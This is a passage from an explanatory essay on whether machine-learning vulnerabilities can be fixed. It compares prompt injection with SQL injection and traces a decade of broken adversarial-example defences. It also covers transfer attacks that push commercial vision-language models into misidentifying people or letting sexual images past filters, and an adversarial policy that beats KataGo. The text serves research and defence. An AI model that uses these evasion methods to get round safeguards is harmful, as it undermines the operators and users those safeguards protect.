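# How machine learning came to treat some model vulnerabilities as permanently unfixable

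## What it means to fix a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone make the system do what its owners did not intend. Software makers normally expect to remove a vulnerability once they know about it, but that expectation has not held for some vulnerabilities in machine-learning models. Since 2013 researchers have studied three families of attack on these models that nobody has managed to prevent completely. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL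 injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection, an older flaw that resembles it.

Many companies and governments now plan for such attacks to succeed sometimes. Whether they are right depends on what would count as a fix and what evidence could show that none will be found.

### Why nobody can edit a model line by line

An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary program can usually point to the lines that cause it, since a person wrote them for a reason. A trained model has no such lines. It consists of numbers, called parameters or weights (billions of them in a large language model), and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the numbers automatically over an enormous number of steps. It starts from arbitrary values, and each step runs the model on some examples, measures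 how far the outputs are from the ones wanted, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Later rounds reward answers that human or automated graders prefer.

A developer who dislikes something a finished model does can train it further on examples of better behaviour. This training changes a great many of the model's parameters at once and may alter behaviour that nobody wanted to change. The developer then has to test the model on a sample of inputs to find out whether the training worked. Researchers can also alter a model's internals directly, but they have only approximate methods for doing so and still have to test the result on a sample of inputs.

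OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Staff traced the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score answers containing the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions rose during training at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

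OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins. It also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction, since the tendency remained in the weights.

### SQL injection and its fix

Security agencies tend to use "mitigation" for any countermeasure, including one that removes a flaw completely. This section uses stricter definitions. A *fix* is a change after which no input of a given kind can cause the failure. A *mitigation* makes the failure rarer, harder to cause or less harmful, but still possible; the instruction about goblins was a mitigation. *Containment* means assuming that a component will sometimes fail and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm. *Residual risk* is the risk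 left after all the mitigations, which someone has to accept or refuse, if necessary by not building the system.

SQL injection has a fix in the strict sense. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. A website that shows customers their balance might build its question by gluing whatever name a visitor typed into a line of SQL:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
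database.run(query)
```

An ordinary name gives an ordinary result. But a visitor can type a quotation mark, which closes the name early, and then more SQL, which the database executes as part of the command. In this way outsiders can read or alter records that are none of their business. The repaired version is no longer:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"
database.run(query, name)
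```

This is a parameterised query, and the question mark is a placeholder. The developer defines the whole command first and passes in the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the text cannot become part of the command, however ingenious the attacker is. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference from a web-security foundation, the database responds to a malicious entry by looking for a customer whose name literally matches the entire string. Cleaning the visitor's text of dangerous characters, a common alternative, doesn't guarantee this separation. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cyber security agency CISA and the FBI describe that approach as brittle and often bypassed.

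The fix does not cover every part of a query. Placeholders can stand only for values, not for table names or sort directions, so OWASP advises developers to check those against a list of permitted entries. It also recommends giving each application's database account no more access than it needs. A login page, for instance, has to read usernames and passwords but never has to write anything. Such containment is worth having even where every query is parameterised.

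SQL injection has a fix, but the flaw persists because too little effort has gone into applying it. The widely used database MySQL gained the necessary feature in 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because attackers had used SQL injection in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks the flaw second, up from third the year before. David C describes it as rare in websites now, which seems inconsistent with that ranking unless websites have improved much faster than software in general. Zorz reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) that CISA was still pressing software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source in September 2026.

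### Phishing, which organisations manage

Phishing has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Scam messages exploit human judgement to trick people into opening malicious links or giving up passwords, and most office jobs involve answering email and clicking links. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* tells organisations that some attempts "will always get through" and recommends four layers of defence: keep the messages from reaching staff, help staff to recognise and report them, limit the damage from those they miss, and respond quickly to incidents. Security engineers call this defence in depth, which means layering imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must beat all of them.

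The guidance describes a real case in which a financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails carrying malware, presented as an invoice that needed urgent attention. A filter stopped 1,750 of them. Of the 50 that reached inboxes, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those cases, the malware failed because the devices were up to date. In the remaining case, it installed itself and tried to contact its operator, but the company detected and blocked the connection, seized the machine and cleaned it within a few hours.

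These numbers probably overstate how well the layers work, because the campaign was a mass mailing with no personal details. Someone who had studied the company and wrote to a single accountant would probably have a better chance of success. The company could also have blocked everything that looked suspicious, but it would have lost genuine email. NCSC treats filter settings as a compromise for each organisation to adjust over time.

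The residual risk is national in scale, and most businesses tolerate it. DSIT and the Home Office's official UK *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the previous twelve months, down from 42% two years earlier. The median reported cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack, of any type, was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Nearly half of businesses had some insurance against cyber risks. In the United States, phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other category, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

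### Virus detection, where perfection is impossible

The filter that caught those 1,750 emails was a malware detector, and there is a mathematical limit on how good such a detector can be. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that spreads by altering other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Suppose a procedure, D, could always determine correctly whether any given program was a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D can exist. The reasoning resembles Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop running.

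David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof shows only that any detector which always gives an answer must be wrong about some program. It doesn't establish how many errors there must be, so a detector could still be right nearly all of the time. Vendors choose a balance between missing viruses, which a detector could avoid by flagging every file, and raising false alarms, which it could avoid by flagging none. The proof also applies only to judging programs. They could still be changed, for example by running a suspicious program so that it can make only some kinds of change to files. Evans adds that similar arguments apply to other kinds of malicious behaviour, so the limit extends well beyond viruses in Cohen's narrow sense. Even so, 81% of the businesses in the UK survey had up-to-date malware protection,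 and it was the main defence in the phishing case.

Cohen did find a complete defence. A computer that shares nothing with other computers cannot catch a virus from them. Cohen calls this isolationism and rejects it as unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

### What the attacker knows

Cohen's paper also gives a simple example of a problem that has defeated many defences of AI models. Its virus marks each infected file by putting the number 1234567 on the first line. A defender can stop that virus by refusing to run any file that begins this way, but an attacker who knows about the check can shorten the number to 123456 and get through. Cohen concluded that although a detector can be made for any particular virus, every detector will miss some viruses.

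An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Adaptive attacks matter for testing, since a defence may stop every attack in an existing collection only because the people who wrote those attacks did not know about it.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system behind the defence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the range as running from "white-box" attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, to "black-box" attackers, who have limited access. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would move the output, and keep adjusting until the model fails. If attackers can see only the model's answers, they have to search by trial and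 error, which takes more attempts and gives the operator a chance to notice. Black-box attacks can still be adaptive, since a patient attacker may work out what the defence is from what it blocks.

### Four kinds of evidence that a flaw is permanent

People who call a flaw permanent may mean that nobody has fixed it, that someone has proved it unfixable, or that the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits. Each of these claims needs separate support.

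A record of failed defences shows that no one has yet found a fix, but it does not prove that none exists. Its weight as evidence depends on how many people tried, how different their ideas were, and whether the attacks that beat them were adaptive. Repeated failure of one approach is weak evidence that a different approach will fail. Someone who had seen only input-cleaning filters fail against SQL injection could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the flaw was permanent, because the remedy came from a different idea.

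An impossibility proof can rule out defences that nobody has thought of yet, which a record of failed defences cannot do. Each proof covers one precisely stated problem under stated assumptions, and both need to be checked against the real system. Cohen's result rules out a virus detector that is correct for every possible program, but many companies sell imperfect detectors. The practical importance of any impossibility proof also depends on how often the guaranteed failure would occur and how much harm it would do.

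Arguments from how a system is built fall somewhere between the two. David C argues that a database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce a boundary between them, whereas a language model processes instructions and data alike as one sequence of tokens. This explains why earlier defences failed and gives reason to expect that similar ones will fail too, but it is weaker than a proof. A model might learn to keep instructions and data separate reliably enough for most purposes, even if its design does not enforce the separation, and the argument no longer applies if someone builds the system differently. David C claims only that "current" models lack the boundary.

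A fix can exist and still reasonably be judged not worth adopting, as with Cohen's isolated computers. That judgement depends on whose losses are counted. CISA and the FBI object that customers, the economy and national security suffer most of the harm when manufacturers decide not to build security in, so a flaw that is not worth fixing to the manufacturer may be well worth fixing to everybody else. The judgement can also go out of date as remedies become less burdensome or as people connect the vulnerable system to things that matter more.

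## Image classifiers: ten years of defences that broke

Of the three families of attack, adversarial examples have the longest record of failed defences. Most of that record concerns image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A typical defence stopped existing attacks when first tested, then failed against an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. One method, adversarial training, has continued to give some protection against adaptive attacks, although a good share of them still succeed.

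### The discovery and its forerunners

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for a very small change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The network labelled every photograph in one altered set an ostrich.

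Random noise does far less damage than changes designed to fool a particular network. When the researchers covered handwritten digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Changes aimed at a particular network were roughly a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also fooled other networks, including ones with a different structure or different training images. When the researchers tested images altered to fool one of their small digit classifiers on another, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. An attacker with no access to a model may therefore be able to build a substitute, find changes that fool it, and use them against the original model.

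The attack had precedents. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded messages with innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting their text into attached images. Filter makers responded with software that could read text in images, and the spammers then covered the images in random specks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, automated this kind of evasion for malicious PDF files. Its method works out which small changes to a file would lower the detector's suspicion score fastest, makes them, and repeats. An attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove any, yet the detectors were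 still easy to evade.

People who worked on spam and malware assumed that opponents would adapt. Computer vision researchers had mostly worked without opponents, and many of them saw the 2013 result as a flaw specific to deep networks (networks with many layers of computation) that better design or training might fix.

### Why many tiny changes add up

In early explanations, deep networks were so complicated that pockets of error formed between their training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that the networks were too simple in one respect. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

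Suppose that an image has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel, that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and that an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs (assuming weights of similar size):

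```
aimed change:    10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01  =  1
random change:  √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01  =  0.01
```

The aimed change is a hundred times as strong, though it changes no pixel by a larger amount. With a million inputs it would be a thousand times as strong. In general, the shift it produces equals the size of the change to each input times the average weight times the number of inputs, so changes too small to see can push a picture with enough pixels over the threshold.

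Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If this near-linearity causes the vulnerability, an attacker should be able to fool a network by calculating once, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it increases the model's error, and then changing all the pixels together by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this one-step attack gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits. The changes were large, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits. On photographs, a change of less than one hundredth of the range was enough to alter a label.

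*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear account "currently generally accepted", while proposing a rival. The linear account has since lost ground as an explanation of deep networks. A common kind of network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that the two lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more joins than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic remains correct for linear classifiers, and the crude attack does work on deep networks, but the reason it works there must be more complicated.

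Goodfellow and his co-authors were hopeful, calling knowledge of the flaw "an opportunity to fix it". They argued that no training method can make a linear classifier resist these attacks, but that a sufficiently large deep network can in principle represent almost any function, including one that resists them. The remaining task was to find a training method that would produce such a function. They first tried mixing correctly labelled attacked images into the training data, which cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered images left the rate between 86% and 90%, about what one would expect from the arithmetic.

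### Defensive distillation

The best-known early defence was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A developer trains one network in the usual way and records the probabilities it assigns to every category for each training image, for example 90% car and 8% lorry. A second network then learns from those probabilities instead of the plain label "car". This was meant to make the second network respond more smoothly to small changes in an image. The defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories.

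In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also stopped the one-step attack. That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that distilled networks were no more resistant than ordinary ones to an attacker who aimed at a chosen wrong label. Most attacks rely on the gradient, a calculation of how a slight change to each pixel would move the model's output. Distillation made the numbers entering the network's last step very large, which flattened the gradient almost to nothing and left attacks with no direction to follow, but it did not remove the adversarial examples. After Carlini and Wagner scaled those numbers back down and made two other minor changes, a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month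 later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image.

Papernot and his colleagues had themselves reported that distillation could shrink gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they said this was why the defence worked. It did explain why the existing attacks failed, but hiding the gradient does not necessarily change which inputs the network gets wrong.

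### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved so difficult, several groups tried instead to detect them, so that a system could reject them. Detection seems easier. It depends on attacked images differing measurably from natural ones, and they often do when the attacker has not accounted for a detector.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. One of them added an extra category, "adversarial", and trained the network to put attacked images in it. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who did know could search for images that the network would put in neither the right category nor the extra one. This search succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than those made without knowledge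 of the detector. On CIFAR-10, for which the paper proposing the detector had made no claims, the detector could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images, even when the attacker did not know about it.

All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples came from the particular attacks used to produce them.

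### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers commonly tested their defences against strong attacks that improve an image over many small steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to be secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived an attacker of a useful gradient. Some included a step, such as coarse rounding of the pixels, through which nobody can calculate a gradient. Others altered the image or the network at random, so that the gradient was different each time. A third group passed the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

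None of this removes the adversarial examples, and an attacker can get round each obstacle. The attacker can replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, average over the randomness, or restate the problem to avoid the long chain. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker set in each defence's own paper. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%. The paper appeared in February, before the conference took place.

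It also lists warning signs that researchers could have checked for when testing their defences. If an attacker with full knowledge of the model does worse than one who can see only its answers, the better-informed attack must be malfunctioning, because that attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, since they can substitute a picture of something else, so a success rate below 100% is evidence of a bad search.

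### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any authors tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences that represented different ideas, all from recent leading conferences, and circumvented every one.

The original tests were usually called adaptive but weren't, because authors often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Some defences also repeated old mistakes. One from 2020 replaced a standard component of the network with one that made the output jump erratically in response to tiny changes, explicitly to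 make gradients useless. The ICLR study had shown two years earlier why that does not work. Combining a new defence with adversarial training often produced a model less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and his colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. The study aimed to show that the published figures were too high. The attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero in every case, but most of the defences turned out to be no better than having no defence. The researchers allowed that some of the underlying ideas might still help if properly implemented and tested.

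Attackers circumvented, at least in part, thirty of the thirty-two defences covered by the three surveys. This is strong evidence of failure because it spans many groups, varied ideas and adaptive attacks. However, Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three surveys, so the record depends heavily on a few unusually capable attackers, and it would have looked much better for the defenders if those few had worked on something else. The record also covers only white-box attackers who make small changes to images. Several theorists have tried to prove that no fix exists, but their assumptions need separate examination. The record does show that a defence which has survived only its own authors' tests deserves little confidence. Carlini and Tramèr were among the researchers who repeated the exercise on language-model defences in 2025.

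### Adversarial training

The two defences in the ICLR study that did not depend on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it. The stronger came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who restated the whole problem as a contest between two optimisers:

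```
min over θ  of the average over (x, y) of  [ max over δ  of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, within a stated limit, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss small despite that change. Ordinary training minimises the loss on x itself, whereas adversarial training finds a δ that makes the loss large for each image and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on x + δ. It repeats both steps throughout training as the network changes.

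If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no permitted change does much harm. They can only approximate the solution, by taking repeated small steps along the gradient, so Mądry and his co-authors checked how good the approximation was. For several images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points and found that it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their evidence is experimental and covers only some networks, so a rare, much worse change could still exist.

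Defences are usually judged by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its best network reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could move each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The paper said that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack its models. This optimism had some basis. Training a network against an attacker had looked intractable but proved manageable, and larger networks did better, which suggested that more computing power would bring further gains. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence in 2018, they measured 47% on CIFAR-10 and said that their results did not invalidate the paper's claims. But the network still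 misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and Athalye and colleagues warned that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

### From 47% to 75%

Progress since then has been real but slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, ranks defended models by how well they withstand AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. Its rules exclude models that use randomness, give no usable gradient, or run an optimisation loop for each image, which are roughly the three tricks from the ICLR study. Even so, its scores are best read as upper limits on robustness. Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so someone who studied a leading model closely might well lower its score.

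*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) raised the record for CIFAR-10 to 73.71%, with the same limit of 8 steps. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) modified that paper's model and reached 75.28%. Its best result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories, was 62.12%, with the attacker limited to 4 steps. About six years of work had raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 47% to 75%, but an attacker could still cause an error on one image in four.

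The Bartoldson study also estimated how much further scale could raise accuracy on attacked images. It trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated. The curves flatten out at about 90%, and getting much beyond the current record by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing. The study then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled its best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer looked like what their labels described, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across and a change of 8 steps is enough to make some of them look like something else or become unrecognisable.

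Part of the remaining gap between 75% and 100% is a fault in the test, because no classifier should call a picture a cat once it no longer looks like one. The rest, about 15 percentage points on these estimates, is a failure of the models. The human study was small and the curves are extrapolations, so both limits are rough. The paper concludes that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible, but that is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because people would not achieve it either.

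Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared undefended models with defended ones from RobustBench on images that nobody had attacked:

| | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.02% | 87.72% |
| ImageNet | 75.78% | 71.66% |

On CIFAR-10 that is about twice as many mistakes. These are averages over models of different designs and ages, so they don't isolate the effect of the defence, and the gap has narrowed among the best models. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly, compared with close to 100% for the best undefended models. A company whose images mostly come from people with no wish to attack it may still decide that the defence is not worth losing even a few percentage points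 of accuracy. It would decide the same even if the defence worked considerably better against attacks.

Some researchers kept looking for a guarantee. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this proof does not show that the answer was right, or that nobody had already tampered with the image.

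### Bugs or features

Most work up to 2018 treated adversarial examples as a malfunction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the models were doing what they had been trained to do. Training teaches a model to use any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns, such as the shape of an ear, mean something to people. Others, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, are faint textures that people don't notice and that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Relying on these features makes a model both accurate on ordinary images and easy to attack.

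Their main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to a particular wrong category, always the same one for a given original category. They then relabelled each image with that wrong category. To a person, every image looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels, and it got 43.7% right. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a network that had learned what a person would learn from the mislabelled images would have scored close to zero. The new network must have learned something from the small alterations that also helped it classify real photographs.

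If this is correct, there is no faulty part to repair. A developer who wants a robust classifier has to stop it from using information that is really in the data, and should expect to lose some accuracy as a result, which fits the figures from RobustBench. Mądry, who co-wrote the paper, had written two years earlier that secure networks were within reach. The paper treats robustness as an additional requirement that people impose because they want models to rely on the same things they do. It does not call robustness unattainable, so his position changed less than it may appear.

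Gorton and Lewis (2025) dispute the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. A layer with 20 units could keep 20 features entirely separate, but it can represent many more if they overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that the small overlaps add up to a large false signal. The arithmetic closely resembles that of 2014, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

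To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features into 20 units. The networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real photograph classifier, was only indirect. A tool that separates a network's overlapping features worked better on versions that had undergone adversarial training. They had no way to alter superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether changing it would change the network's vulnerability. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of vulnerability and think that it may be the main one. They suggest that the alterations to the mislabelled images carried overlapping traces of useful features, from which the new network could learn.

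Both accounts fit that experiment, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted. Whether to expect a fix depends partly on which account is right. If vulnerable models rely on fragile but real information, making them robust will always reduce their accuracy, however large they are. If the trouble is crowding, a bigger network might become mostly robust without losing accuracy, and Mądry's group did find that robust networks needed much more capacity than ordinary ones. Neither account includes a proof that the weakness must remain.

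### Which attacker the research served

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) made a different criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Defence papers nearly always assumed that the attacker was given a correctly classified image and could change it only imperceptibly, but real attackers rarely face that restriction. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Somebody who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or draw on it, because viewers don't mind the changes as long as they can recognise the content. An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter anything, and can try ordinary images until one is misclassified.

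Gilmer and his colleagues argued that most defence papers were solving abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. They asked authors to state what their attacker wanted, knew and could do. Whether a defence addresses a real threat is a separate question from whether a fix is possible. A model with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would count as fixed against changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value, but a determined attacker could still attack it with stickers, crops and odd camera angles. A robust accuracy score, such as 75%, therefore does not measure how secure a system is overall.

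The criticism also helps explain why people felt so little urgency about a problem that thousands of papers had addressed. Spam and malware attackers had never needed to be subtle, and few people could point to anyone harmed by an imperceptible change to an image.

### Vision models in 2026

That has begun to change, because people now ask AI systems what a picture shows and believe the answer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial vision-language models (models that answer questions about images in prose), including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get the models to mistake one person for another or to get sexual images past their filters, with success rates from 22% to 100% depending on the model and the task. Because they had no access to the models'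 weights, the researchers computed their alterations on freely available image models and relied on transfer, which Szegedy's group had reported in 2013. They deliberately used only basic methods that had been public for about a decade.

Here the change has to be imperceptible, which answers part of Gilmer's objection. Suppose a social-media user asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is real. The attack works only if the photograph looks normal to the user while the model answers as if it were a different picture. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because its answer may be honest and harmless for that other picture.

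The attack has limits. If a user asked a model with access to current news who had died that day, no altered picture could by itself make the model name a living celebrity. The attacker would also have to influence the question. Zhang and colleagues note that images designed to carry a jailbreak or a hidden instruction transfer between models much less reliably than images designed to be misrecognised. However, they regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could test several versions in private and post the one that worked.

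Operators have some mitigations that academic tests leave out. Fenaux and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights secret and limit how many queries each user makes, which guards against most attacks other than transfer attacks, which are developed on a substitute model. In their tests of nine attacks on 181 models, transfer worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended, so a company may gain a little by not disclosing whether its model is defended. Such secrecy makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't remove any of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues call the robustness of these systems "largely unsolved" and advise that, until the problem is solved, nobody should present a model's account of an image as authoritative.

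## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs could beat

The image classifiers in those studies were at best roughly as good as people at recognising pictures, so their weakness might have been one that more capable models would not share. Go is a good test of this possibility because the best Go programs have for years been far stronger than any person. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that plays Go badly but still beats one of the strongest of these programs nearly every time.

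### KataGo and the opponent trained to beat it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, KataGo uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with 512 visits per move, rates more than 600 Elo points above the world's top player.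 A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 97 games in 100.

They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game, and when looking ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

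The first weakness the adversary found concerned passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. The researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result, and the adversary lost the next 1,000 games. The rule fixed this one narrow failure but introduced a new weakness, because in some standoffs whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass.

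When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, the adversary found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group that looks doomed, KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring. Someone who had played for a few months might find the moves that save the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wu, commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed out that in many such positions, editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the other tactical features stay in place.

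The ring attack works with or without the rule about passing. Against the unmodified program, the adversary won this often:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

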